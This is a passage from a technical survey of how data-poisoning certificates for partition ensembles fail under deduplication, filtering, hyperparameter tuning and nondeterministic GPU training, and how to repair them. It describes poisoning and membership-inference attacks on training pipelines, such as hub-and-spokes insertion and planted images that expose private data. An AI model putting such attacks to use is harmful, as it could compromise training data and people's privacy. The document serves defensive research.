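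If the deduplication program keeps one image from each cluster of near-duplicates, the attacker needs the hub-and-spokes design. The target is the hub, and the attacker makes up to eight spokes by adjusting images until they have the required feature vectors. If the target is in the dataset, deduplication removes most of the spokes. The attacker also adds a checkerboard pattern to the spokes to make them easier for the model to memorize.

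The experiments used 250 target images from CIFAR-10 and a popular deduplication program with its default threshold of 0.9. The table gives the share of targets in the training data that the attack identified at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Deduplication | Inserted images per target | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| None, best earlier attack | 8 | 30.5% |
| Delete every copy or near-duplicate | 1 | 99.6% |
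| Exact copies only, keep one | 1 | 45.6% |
| Near-duplicates, keep one | 8 | 96.0% |

The third figure is lower because the program has an even chance of keeping the attacker's copy. The hub-and-spokes attack does not need the exact threshold. When the guessed threshold was off by 2%, about six spokes still survived on average if the target was absent, compared with one if it was present.

Debenedetti and colleagues then combined deduplication with DP-SGD, a common method of differentially private training. They inserted 256 near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image, the target, removed near-duplicates from the dataset, and trained 128 models, some with the target in the original data and some without. The original datasets with and without the target differed by one image, but after deduplication they differed by 256.

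| ε according to the analysis of DP-SGD | ε estimated from the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

An ε of 1 means that one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, apart from a small allowance for failure. An ε of 7.5 allows a factor of about 1,800. The analysis of DP-SGD was correct for the dataset that DP-SGD received, but the attacker changed the dataset before deduplication.

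This is the same error as applying a vote certificate to data the pipeline has not yet deduplicated. In the privacy attack, the attacker supplies the spokes and an honest person supplies the hub, whereas an attacker targeting a vote would supply the hub and rely on spokes that honest people had already contributed. Planting spokes would help little, since each one would use part of the attacker's budget and removing it in deduplication would only undo the attacker's own change.

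Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because models memorize repeated data much more readily. A partition ensemble has less need to remove exact copies, because together they can influence only one vote.

Hu and colleagues later showed that if clusters of near-duplicates are well separated, the size of the largest cluster bounds the loss of privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a language model with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens "after sampling and packing". Sampling could include a document up to seven times, and packing could split it between sequences. They note that repeated sequences count separately, so a document that appears in seven sequences has a guarantee of only ε ≤ 14 by the usual rule for group privacy. The guarantee does not cover the earlier filtering or the tokenizer, which Google had trained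 without differential privacy.

### Filters that rank, count or compare

A quality filter is a per-example step if it scores each text with a fixed model and keeps those above a fixed threshold. If it instead keeps the 50,000 highest-scoring texts, inserting a text with a high score displaces the lowest-scoring of them. Each insertion then changes at most two shards, so the cat photograph's radius falls from 45 to 22.

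Frequency filters can have much larger effects, because one example can determine whether the filter keeps a whole category. Ghitu and Wicker kept only examples that used the "top 150 tools" in a larger collection, which left 50,000 examples that they split into 500 shards. Their threat model counts changes to the training set that the defender splits, so the certificate appears to cover changes to the 50,000 selected examples but not to the larger collection.

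Suppose the ranking is by frequency, the tools in places 150 and 151 each have 100 examples, and the tie-break favors the first. One more example of the second tool would replace the first tool's 100 examples with 101 new ones. A hash would spread these 201 examples over about 165 of the 500 shards. Even a unanimous vote, with a gap of 500, would then have a radius of at most ⌊500/330⌋ = 1.

The defender can avoid this by listing the tools before collecting data. Otherwise, a wide margin at the cutoff helps. If each example uses one tool and the 150th most common tool appears in M more examples than the 151st, altering the list takes at least M changes.

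Filters that compare examples with a reference set are harder to bound. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studied pipelines that use private images to select similar public images for training. One method scores each public image by its highest similarity to any private image and keeps the top scorers. A private image can therefore affect many shards even though no sub-model trains on it.

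Private images vary greatly in how much they influence the scores. In one medical dataset, 98.28% of them were not the closest match for any public image, so they had no effect. Removing a few private images and counting the changes would therefore probably give an estimated sensitivity of zero, even though the other 1.72% determined all the scores.

Wahdany and colleagues exploited this influence by planting public images that the filter would select only if a particular private image was present. With 100 private satellite images, they identified up to 21.4% of those used, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Instead of training a model each time, they saved computation by checking whether the filter selected the planted images. They had separately confirmed that five such images leave a detectable trace in a model trained on a million.

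Adding noise to make the selection differentially private at ε = 100 reduced the share of private images identified by an attack on the similarity scores from 98.4% to 5.4%. The noise hides the influence of one image but does not keep the selection the same, which a vote certificate requires.

Filters that remove suspected poison can also leak information about the training data. FoolsGold is a defense for federated learning, in which many participants send updates to a shared model. It reduces the influence of participants whose updates look alike, since they may be one attacker using several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues added an attacking participant whose photographs showed the same person as a target participant's. If the target was present, FoolsGold suppressed both, and the model stopped improving on the attacker's photographs. The attack inferred whether the target was present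 with 85% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for an attack that did not use the filter. A defender who runs a similar filter on the whole dataset before splitting it may remove some poison, but loses the certificate.

### Removing near-duplicates without losing the certificate

The simplest repair is to split the data with an ordinary hash and remove near-duplicates within each shard. The sensitivity is then 1, but most near-duplicates stay in the dataset, because two of them usually have different pixel sums and share a shard only about once in 250 cases. That may be acceptable, because no sub-model trains on two near-duplicates, although similar images in different shards may still lead several sub-models to make the same mistakes.

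A locality-sensitive hash is designed to give similar images the same value. One version uses a fixed encoder and eight fixed random directions, and records whether an image's feature vector points toward or away from each direction. The eight results form one of 256 possible codes, and each code corresponds to one shard. If the angle between two images' vectors is θ radians, they have the same result for a given direction with probability 1 − θ/π. The two images match on all eight directions, and so go to the same shard, 29% of the time at a cosine similarity of 0.9 and 69% of the time at 0.99.

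| Where the program looks for near-duplicates | Sensitivity (s) | Radius if G = 90 | Near-duplicate pairs it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | up to k | 0 | all |
| Groups of five shards, ordinary hash | 5 | 9 | 2% |
| Each shard, ordinary hash | 1 | 45 | 0.4% |
| Each shard, locality-sensitive hash | 1 | 45 | 29–69% |

The vote gap in the last row would probably not stay at 90, because a hash that keeps similar images together may fill one shard with trucks and another with birds, and a sub-model trained without cat images cannot recognize a cat. The defender can use 20 directions instead of eight and then apply an ordinary hash to the resulting code. This spreads most of the trucks across shards, but the chance that two images share a shard falls to about 40% at a similarity of 0.99 and 5% at 0.9. The encoder and the directions must also be fixed before the attack, or the hash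 itself becomes a shared step.

Another idea is to limit how many others each image can remove. A limit of four does not guarantee s = 5, however, because one removal can change which later images are removed. Suppose a program goes through the images in a fixed order, and each survivor removes its later near-duplicates. In a chain of 41 images, each in a different shard, each image resembles only its neighbors. The first removes the second, the third survives and removes the fourth, and so on. If an attacker inserts an image that removes the first, the second survives and removes the third. Every image in the chain that was kept is now removed, and every one that was removed is now kept, although no image removes more than one other.

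A sound version limits the number of shards an image can affect. The program uses each image alone to compute a list of four other shards in which that image may cause near-duplicates to be removed. It decides all removals based on the original dataset before carrying any out, so one removal cannot lead to another. An insertion then affects its own shard and at most four others, so s = 5 and the cat photograph's radius is 9.

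The defender can also keep deduplication across the whole dataset and prove a bound for that particular dataset. Suppose the program removes every image that has another within a certain angle, and no image in the dataset has more than three others within twice that angle. Any two images close to the same inserted image are within twice the angle of each other, so the inserted image can be close to at most four existing ones. Each change then affects at most five shards, and the radius is again 9. This needs a strict threshold, though, because doubling the angle for a similarity of 0.9 lowers the similarity to 0.62, and many unrelated photographs may be that similar.

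Clustering the images first and sending each cluster to one shard can keep near-duplicates together, but it can also let one inserted image change two shards, because the clusters depend on the whole dataset. Suppose a program links every pair of near-duplicates and treats linked images as one cluster. Cluster A has 30 images in shard 12, and cluster B has 50 in shard 200. If the attacker inserts a near-duplicate of an image in each, the two clusters merge, and all 50 images from B may move to shard 12, changing both shards.

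An inserted image that links 40 clusters, each in a different shard, can merge them and change all 40 shards. If the program numbers the clusters and assigns them to shards in order, merging just two can renumber all the later ones and change every shard. Removing a linking image splits one cluster into several. A locality-sensitive hash avoids this because its boundaries are fixed, so inserting an image, even near a boundary, does not move any other image to a different shard.

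## Hyperparameters chosen with the whole dataset

Data can also determine how the sub-models train. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of epochs (passes over the data), the network architecture or the number of shards. Defenders usually train with several settings, compare accuracies on held-back images and keep the best. If they do this with the pooled data, the chosen setting is the output of a shared step, just like a list of selected features.

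Suppose a defender compares learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 on 5,000 held-back training images. Both models classify 2,800 correctly, and the defender breaks ties in favor of 0.1. An attacker then inserts one image into the held-back set, with a label that only the 0.01 model predicts. The 0.01 model now leads 2,801 to 2,800, so all 250 sub-models train at 0.01 instead of 0.1. Because one insertion changes the training of all k sub-models, the sensitivity is k and the certified radius is zero. If the defender chooses the number of shards this way, the same insertion changes how the training data is split.

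The proof fails even when the defender chooses between only two learning rates. The attacker can then produce only two ensembles, whereas a shared encoder has countless possible values, but nothing limits how many of the 250 votes differ between those two ensembles. A short list of options can even make an attack easier to plan, because the attacker can train both ensembles, find a photograph on which they disagree, and then try to change which learning rate is chosen. However, a short list also lets the defender check every option.

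### Trusted, held-out and test images

A trusted validation set, made of labeled images that the attacker cannot alter, only partly protects the choice of hyperparameters. The defender still uses those images to compare models trained on untrusted data, so an inserted training example can change which setting the defender chooses. The choice is independent of the attack only if the trial models also train on trusted data.

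Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues measured this effect in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023). They used a trusted validation set to tune the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. In a small example with 16 training points per class, the best strength changed considerably with the position of a single poisoned point. In a larger experiment, they trained classifiers to distinguish the digits 0 and 8 and replaced up to 35% of the 5,000 training images with poisoned ones. The selected strength rose with the amount of poison and then leveled off.

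That shift protected the classifier, since error rose much more when Carnerero-Cano and colleagues kept the strength that suited clean data. But even a helpful shift invalidates a vote certificate, because its proof requires the setting to stay the same. The smallest attack in the larger experiment used 350 images, or 7% of the data, so these results do not show that a few insertions could change a choice based on thousands of images.

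Holding out part of the untrusted data is more common. *RandAugment* (2019), for example, selected its image-augmentation settings on 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images. An attacker who can poison such a dataset can influence both the trial models and the held-out images used to evaluate them. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part, does not prevent this, since poison can appear in every split.

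Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, built a small example without any trusted data. They trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on 40 points and tuned the penalty for misclassifying them. Raising the penalty only reduced accuracy, but after they added eight outliers to one class, the best penalty was around 8. They were concerned about privacy, because anyone who saw the chosen penalty could infer whether the outliers were in the data.

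Choosing a setting by its certified accuracy on the test set causes a different problem. Each image's certificate is correct if the setting is treated as fixed, but the reported average is too high because the defender picked the setting that happened to suit those images. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, so the best of ten equally good settings would look up to about 0.8 points better than it is. Reporting results for every setting, as Levine and Feizi do for 50, 250 and 1,000 shards, avoids this bias. If the defender deploys whichever setting scores best, the choice also depends on the training data, so the certificate fails as before.

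### The AutoAugment case

In their paper on the lethal dose conjecture, Wang and colleagues reported doubling DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10. The gain came from a data-driven choice of this kind. They trained the sub-models with a ready-made augmentation policy, a list of image alterations such as rotations and contrast changes, each with a probability and a strength.

The policy came from *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018). A controller network proposes a policy, a small classifier trains with it, and the classifier's validation accuracy guides the next proposal. The CIFAR-10 search used 4,000 images drawn at random from the 50,000 training images. The search evaluated about 15,000 policies in 5,000 GPU-hours, and the final policy combined the best five.

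Some of the images that Wang and colleagues split into shards had therefore already shaped the policy. The policy is a constant only if the attacker arrived after Cubuk and colleagues published it. Otherwise, altering one of those 4,000 images could change the policy for every sub-model, so the radius is zero.

The gain does not depend on this overlap, since it also appeared with policies found using datasets other than the one DPA split. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a policy that Cubuk and colleagues had found using 6,000 ImageNet photographs, and the number of changes DPA could tolerate again roughly doubled at similar certified accuracy. On German traffic signs, that number more than tripled with a policy found using photographs of house numbers.

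A random policy might not work as well as a learned one. Cubuk and colleagues trained one large network on all of CIFAR-10 and measured an average error of 3.1% with random policies, compared with 2.6% for the learned policy and 3.9% for standard augmentation. But Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, also reached 3.1% without any policy. Since they applied Cutout along with every policy, the random policies may have added nothing.

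Besides changing the augmentation policy, Wang and colleagues lowered the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.005, reduced the batch size from 128 to 16 and raised the number of epochs from 200 to 600. Their description of the setup does not explain how they chose these values. If they tuned them on the CIFAR-10 training images, that would be a second leak, present even with the ImageNet policy. They also chose the number of shards so that the sub-models' test accuracy matched that of the original DPA. This is a flaw in the evaluation rather than a leak, and it could slightly bias the comparison.

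### Running every candidate

The first fix is to train a complete ensemble with each hyperparameter setting from a list chosen in advance. If every ensemble predicts the same class, the smallest of their radii is valid for the whole pipeline.

To see why, let R_j be the radius of the ensemble with setting j, and let D′ differ from D by r changes, where r is no larger than any R_j. The pipeline may select a different setting on D′, but it must still be one of the candidates. That setting's ensemble predicted the same class on D as the originally selected one, and r changes cannot alter its prediction. The argument holds for any selection rule, even one that the attacker controls.

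For the cat photograph, with 250 shards and three learning rates, the votes might be:

| Learning rate | Cat votes | Dog votes | Vote gap | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 60 | 90 | 45 |
| 0.03 | 140 | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 85 | 43 | 21 |

The valid radius is 21, whichever learning rate the pipeline selects. If the third ensemble had predicted "dog", this method would give no certificate.

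One poor candidate can therefore greatly reduce what the combined method certifies. Suppose the candidates are 50, 250 and 1,000 shards. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's ensemble with 1,000 shards classified 44.52% of test images correctly, so the combined method cannot correctly certify more than that. Its radius also cannot exceed 25, the limit for 50 votes. It is better to fix the number of shards in advance, since the choice mainly reflects how much accuracy the defender will give up for a larger radius.

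Levine and Feizi trained 250 CIFAR-10 sub-models in about 2.4 hours of GPU time, or 0.58 minutes per shard. Training each sub-model with three learning rates would take 7.3 hours, and each test image would need 750 predictions instead of 250. The extra training time may be small in practice, because ordinary tuning also trains models with every setting.

The method suits *RandAugment*, which compared only five settings on CIFAR-10 and matched the best earlier results or came within 0.1 percentage points of them. At DPA's usual training times, five ensembles would take about 12 GPU-hours. Training an ensemble for each of AutoAugment's 15,000 trial policies would take about four years on one GPU. Even that would not be enough, because the controller could have proposed different policies with different data, so the menu includes every policy it might propose. Cubuk and colleagues count about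 2.9 × 10³² of them, before combining the best five.

### Letting the shards vote on a setting

The second repair is to choose the setting by a vote as well:

1. Each shard sets aside some of its images, trains a trial model with each setting on the rest, and votes for the setting with the highest accuracy on the images set aside.
2. The setting with the most votes wins, with a fixed rule for ties.
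3. Every shard trains its sub-model with that setting, and the sub-models vote on the test input.

Inserting or removing an example changes one shard, so it changes at most one vote for a setting. The vote gap between the top two settings gives a selection radius, just as the gap between the top two classes gives a prediction radius. The valid radius is the smaller of the two. Within the selection radius, the same setting wins, so every untouched shard produces the same sub-model. Within the prediction radius, the sub-models that did change cannot change the prediction. The attacker's budget does not have to be split between the two votes, because r changes affect the same shards, at most r of them, in both.

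Suppose 140 shards vote for a learning rate of 0.1, 70 for 0.03 and 40 for 0.01, and ties go to the setting listed first. The gap between the top two settings is 70, so the selection radius is 35. The cat photograph's prediction radius with the winning setting is 45, so its valid radius is 35, the smaller of the two. A photograph with a prediction radius of 20 has a valid radius of 20.

The selection radius caps the radius of every prediction, and it is smallest when the top two settings are almost equally good. If the vote were 110 to 105 to 35, the gap would be 5 and no prediction could have a radius above 2. Combining the repairs can raise this limit. The third setting cannot overtake the first with 37 or fewer changes, so the defender only has to train full ensembles with the first two. Both predict "cat" for the cat photograph, with radii of 45 and 35, so the valid radius is 35 instead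 of 2.

Small shards will often produce close votes. If a shard of 200 photographs sets aside 40 for validation, an accuracy near 35% has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, which can easily hide the difference between two learning rates. If each shard has a 60% chance of picking the better of two settings, the typical vote is 150 to 100 and the selection radius is 25.

A simpler alternative is to train each sub-model with the setting chosen for its own shard. No information passes between shards, so the sensitivity is 1 and there is no selection radius. However, many sub-models may train with a poor setting. This approach works better if the defender has a trusted validation set, because every shard can use all of it to choose a setting. The shards can then adapt to poison, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' classifiers did, without affecting each other.

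| Method, with three learning rates | Radius for the cat photograph | GPU-hours for training | Predictions per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate fixed in advance | 45 | 2.4 | 250 |
| One choice from pooled data | 0 | depends on the tuning | 250 |
| Every candidate | 21 | 7.3 | 750 |
| Vote on the setting | 35 | up to 9.7 | 250 |
| Each shard keeps its favorite | 45 if the vote gap stays at 90 | up to 9.7 | 250 |

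The last two training costs assume three trial models per shard and a fourth training run on all of the shard's images.

### Private hyperparameter tuning

Tuning causes a similar problem in differential privacy. If each training run has a privacy parameter of ε, and a developer does m runs with different settings and releases the best model, the usual rule for combining private computations bounds the total privacy loss by mε. Papernot and Steinke show that for some algorithms, the loss from a fixed number of runs can be that large.

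Choosing the number of runs at random greatly reduces the total privacy loss. Liu and Talwar showed in 2019 that if the number follows a geometric distribution and the developer releases only the best result, the total is at most 3ε. Papernot and Steinke extended this to a family of distributions with a parameter η, for which the total is (2 + η)ε. The earlier result corresponds to η = 1, and η = 0 gives 2ε. With ε = 1, the total could reach 10 for ten fixed runs, compared with 3 or 2 for the random schemes, however many runs take place. Lower values of η reduce the privacy loss further but tend to produce fewer runs, and so a worse model. According to *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), any tuning method that is even weakly useful must have a privacy loss of roughly 2ε.

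Ghazi and colleagues also let the candidates have different privacy parameters. The total privacy parameter is then about twice that of the released candidate, even if the search also ran less private ones. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) studies the related task of accepting the first candidate whose chance of success passes a threshold, and allows the threshold to change during the search. *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, 2025) replaces near-random search with one that uses earlier results to decide what to try next.

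Like noisy data selection, these methods do not repair a vote certificate, because they do not guarantee that the same setting is chosen on neighboring datasets. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) tunes on a random subset to reduce both privacy loss and computation. This does not help either, because a vote certificate must hold in the worst case, where all the attacker's examples land in the subset.

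Voting on the setting avoids the loss of radius that grows with the number of runs. Additional candidates take more computing time, but they can reduce the radius only by splitting the vote.

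## Random and nondeterministic training

Two training runs on the same 200 photographs with the same hyperparameters can produce different models. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights, shuffle the examples and crop the images, and on a GPU the arithmetic can also vary from run to run. The vote from an untouched shard can therefore change, which the proof assumes cannot happen.

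### Sorting and seeding

Levine and Feizi define a sub-model as a function of a set of examples, which has no order, but ordinary training depends on order because it updates the weights after each small batch. An attacker could therefore change all 250 sub-models merely by reordering the training file. One inserted image can also reorder the other 249 shards if a program shuffles the whole dataset before hashing the images into shards.

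DPA avoids this by sorting each shard before training, first by the images' pixel values and then by their labels. An inserted image changes the order within its own shard, but the proof already assumes that the attacker controls that shard's vote.

DPA then seeds the random number generator with the shard number, so sub-model 8 always trains with seed 8. The proof would also hold if every sub-model used the same seed, but this usually made the ensemble less accurate. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, accuracy was 55.24% with one seed and 55.65% with separate seeds. The largest difference was on MNIST, where separate seeds raised the accuracy of SS-DPA with 3,000 shards from 91.60% to 93.90%, although the average sub-model became slightly less accurate. Levine and Feizi suggest that sub-models with the same seed crop their images in the same pattern and so tend to make the same mistakes.

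A defender could draw the seeds at random instead of using shard numbers, as long as the draw does not depend on the data. If sub-model i uses random numbers ωᵢ, its vote on x is f(Pᵢ, ωᵢ, x), which can change only if Pᵢ or ωᵢ changes. The proof holds for every possible draw, so the certificate has no failure probability, even if the attacker knows the seeds. A different draw might give a vote gap of 86 instead of 90, and the radius for that ensemble would then be 43.

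Choosing the seed with the best validation accuracy would make it a hyperparameter tuned on the whole dataset, with the consequences already described. Seeding from the clock is harmless if the clock is read once, before training begins, and the attacker cannot influence when that happens. But if sub-models are trained in sequence and each is seeded from the clock when its training starts, its seed depends on how long the earlier shards took, and therefore on how many examples they contained.

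### One stream of random numbers for all the shards

A program that sets its random seed only once, at the start, can leak information between shards in the same way. For example, it might train shards 1 to 250 in turn, with each sub-model continuing the random number stream where the previous one stopped. In each epoch, training uses three random numbers per image, one for shuffling and two for the crop position.

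If an attacker inserts one image into shard 3, sub-model 3 uses 600 more random numbers over 200 epochs, so sub-model 4 starts 600 places further along the stream. Sub-model 4 then gets different starting weights, a different shuffle and different crops, although shard 4 has not changed. The same happens to every later sub-model, so one insertion changes 248 of the 250. An attacker who adjusts the image's pixels so that it hashes to shard 1 can change all 250, so the sensitivity is k and the certified radius is zero.

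A label-flip certificate can still hold despite this leak. Flipping a label doesn't change the number of images in each shard, so every sub-model normally starts at the same place in the stream as it would without the flip. This reasoning fails if training stops when accuracy levels off, because a flipped label can then change the number of epochs.

Training the shards in parallel does not solve the problem if several GPUs take shards from a queue and each keeps its own running stream. An extra image in shard 3 delays one GPU, so another GPU takes the next shard, and the assignment of streams to shards changes from then on.

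The simplest fix is to reset the generator with the shard number before training each sub-model, as DPA does. A counter-based generator removes the running stream by computing the random number at position i directly from the seed and i. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses one to make a language model's training repeatable. In a partition ensemble, the position must count from the start of each sub-model's training, because a single count running through all the shards would shift just as the stream did.

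### Why the same sum can have two answers

A fixed seed controls the random numbers but not the order in which a GPU adds numbers together. The GPU rounds each sum to a limited number of digits, so the order can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighboring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and adding the 1 last gives 1.

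Most sums in training differ between runs only in their last digits, but training involves a great many sums. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads. With a common method called an atomic add, each thread adds its part to the total when it finishes, so small differences in timing change the order of the additions, which can change the rounding. Some programs also choose between several methods for the same operation while running, and this can change the rounding too.

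One could treat the order of additions as another random draw, fixed like the seeds. The proof would then hold only if the other shards did not affect that order, which is doubtful if several sub-models share a GPU and one of them now has an extra image to process. Even then, nobody could record and replay the order, so a defender who removed 10 suspicious images and retrained would get new votes from all 250 shards, including those that had contained none of the 10.

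Saving the trained sub-models does not solve this, because the certificate also covers the models that would have resulted from a different dataset.

### How much repeated runs differ

In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained the same CIFAR-10 image classifier 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of test accuracy with one seed was 74% of its value with different seeds, and that of test loss was 87%. They conclude that GPU variation accounts for most of the differences between runs. Variance is a better measure of each source's share, however, and squaring the ratios gives about 55% for accuracy and 76% for loss. With 50 runs per group, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 10%.

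The relevant measure for a vote certificate is how often two runs predict different classes. Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured this on CIFAR-10 with a 14-layer network in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 models for each. When only the GPU library's low-level operations varied, two models disagreed on an average of 10.5% of test images. When all sources varied, including the starting weights and the shuffling, the average was 10.7%.

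Summers and Dinneen explain the similarity by showing how unstable training is. They changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows and kept everything else the same. After three epochs, the altered and original models differed in accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Both ended near 90%, but across many such runs, one tiny change produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources together. Any source that changes the weights at all can therefore cause almost as much variation as all the sources combined.

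These models had 50,000 training images each. A DPA sub-model trained on 200 images is right only about a third of the time, so its predictions are probably less stable. Linear models, by contrast, stayed close to their original training course after a one-bit change. The linear classifiers in SS-DPA should therefore change few votes if the encoder stays fixed. But the encoder is a deep network, and retraining it without deterministic operations could change the features for every classifier.

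Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, trained a small network 1,000 times on Cora, a set of 2,708 linked scientific papers. They left only one operation nondeterministic, a sum used in graph networks. Each run produced different weights, but after ten epochs the models' outputs differed by only about four parts in a million on average, which would rarely change a vote. Different weights are enough to invalidate the proof, but they do not show that predictions are unstable.

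Training that is deterministic on one machine may produce a different model on another. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained an image classifier and the language model GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical models, but runs on different types diverged.

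A mixed cluster can therefore leak information between shards even if every GPU in it is deterministic. If an extra image makes shard 3 take longer, the scheduler may send shard 4 to a different type of GPU, where training produces a different sub-model. The defender can prevent this by using one type of GPU throughout or by assigning each shard to a GPU type in advance.

### What deterministic training costs

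Seeding alone does not make GPU training deterministic, so the program must also select deterministic operations. In Summers and Dinneen's test, these operations slowed the GPU library by about 15%. A 15% slowdown would add about 20 minutes to the 2.4 hours of GPU time for Levine and Feizi's 250 CIFAR-10 sub-models.

The slowdown from requiring determinism varies widely between operations. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that a deterministic version of a plain sum was at most 8% slower than the fastest alternative on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested, but training their graph network deterministically took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18. They also got an error when they requested a deterministic version of one operation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and they warn that its documentation on the subject may be incomplete. A defender should therefore train a few sub-models twice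 and check that the results match bit for bit. A mismatch proves that training is nondeterministic, but nondeterministic training can still produce matching results in a few runs.

Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical models on all three types of GPU by calculating in 64-bit precision and rounding each layer's result to 32 bits. Two GPUs sometimes still rounded the same result in different directions, so the first machine recorded which way it had rounded and the second copied those decisions where necessary. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long on the first machine and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the second.

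For large language models, much of the slowdown from deterministic training has come from attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a fast implementation of attention, reduces throughput by up to 37.9%, and that better scheduling makes deterministic gradient calculation up to 1.28 times faster. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

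By September 2026, *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) had removed the slowdown from making that calculation deterministic on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. It rounds each partial result to a whole number on a scale fixed in advance. Sums of whole numbers are exact, so the order in which the threads finish doesn't affect the result. The deterministic version was 5% faster than the fastest nondeterministic one.

Whole training systems can now be deterministic too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier language model, as deterministic from end to end. Donaghy and colleagues built OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that anyone can rerun a step of its training on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or a CPU and get exactly the same bits. They perform every sum in the same fixed order on all hardware, which makes training somewhat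 slower. A partition ensemble usually doesn't need identical results across different hardware, since its certificate only requires repeatability on the hardware the defender uses.

### A certificate that allows for unstable votes

A defender who cannot make training deterministic can still prove a weaker result. Suppose each of the 250 sub-models has a 2% chance of voting differently if the defender retrains it on the same shard. Let F be the number of untouched sub-models whose votes change for this reason. After r insertions or removals, at most r + F votes differ from the recorded ones. The original arithmetic then shows that cat still wins if

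2(r + F) ≤ G.

With G = 90, that means r + F ≤ 45. The defender chooses an allowance t for unstable votes and states a radius of 45 − t. The certificate can fail only if F exceeds t.

If the votes change independently of each other, F follows a binomial distribution, and

P(F > t) ≤ Σ C(250, j) × 0.02ʲ × 0.98²⁵⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from t + 1 to 250.

The average number of changed votes is 5, but the allowance must also cover runs in which more votes change. The table also shows the result for a rate of 10.5%, the average disagreement that Summers and Dinneen measured.

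| Accepted chance of failure | Allowance at 2% | Radius at 2% | Allowance at 10.5% | Radius at 10.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 34 | 38 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13 | 32 | 42 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 18 | 27 | more than 45 | none |

At 2%, the defender has to give up about a quarter of the original radius of 45 to get 99% confidence. At 10.5%, the defender has to give up most of it. These radii are somewhat pessimistic because the calculation treats every unstable vote as moving from cat to dog, when in practice some would move from dog to cat.

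The defender can estimate the rate by retraining the ensemble and comparing the new votes with the recorded ones. Ten retrainings would take about 24 GPU-hours and give 2,500 votes on each test image. If 50 of them had changed, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a careful defender would use a somewhat higher figure. The estimate also applies to the unpoisoned dataset, because the shards in question are identical in both. The defender needs a separate estimate for each test image, since a photograph that is ambiguous to most sub-models will have many more unstable votes than an easy one.

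Independence is the most doubtful assumption. It is reasonable if the changes come from thread timing in separate training runs, but it fails if a software update or a new type of GPU affects all 250 sub-models at once. Without independence, an average of 5 changed votes could mean that 46 votes change together in 5 out of every 46 retrainings. In the worst case, retraining would then overturn the prediction about 11% of the time even without an attack, so the defender could not claim 99% confidence at any radius.

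The failure probability also applies to each retraining separately. With an allowance of 11 votes, the chance of exceeding it is about 0.5%, so a defender who retrains every day for a year should expect it to be exceeded about twice for the cat photograph. The prediction would not necessarily change each time, because a change usually requires both an attack and an unlucky set of votes.

Levine and Feizi chose separate shards partly to avoid a chance of error. An earlier approach would have trained each sub-model on an independent random subset of the data. For an MNIST-sized dataset with 50 labels per sub-model and 200 flipped labels, they calculated that a random subset would contain a flipped label 15.4% of the time, while at most 16.7% of separate shards would contain one. Random subsets would gain little, and the defender would have to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of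 sub-models, which reduces the radius and adds a chance of error.

### Votes drawn at random

Sub-models can also introduce randomness after training. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and many systems then draw one at random. The temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1, it draws using the unchanged probabilities.

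In the preference-training experiments by Ghitu and Wicker, the 20 sub-models voted at a temperature of 0.25 in the stability tests and 0.15 in the validity tests. Their certificates assume that an untouched sub-model casts the same vote again. This is true if each sub-model samples with its own fixed seed, but they do not mention one in their description of the experiments. With fresh random draws, the certificates would have to allow for changed votes.

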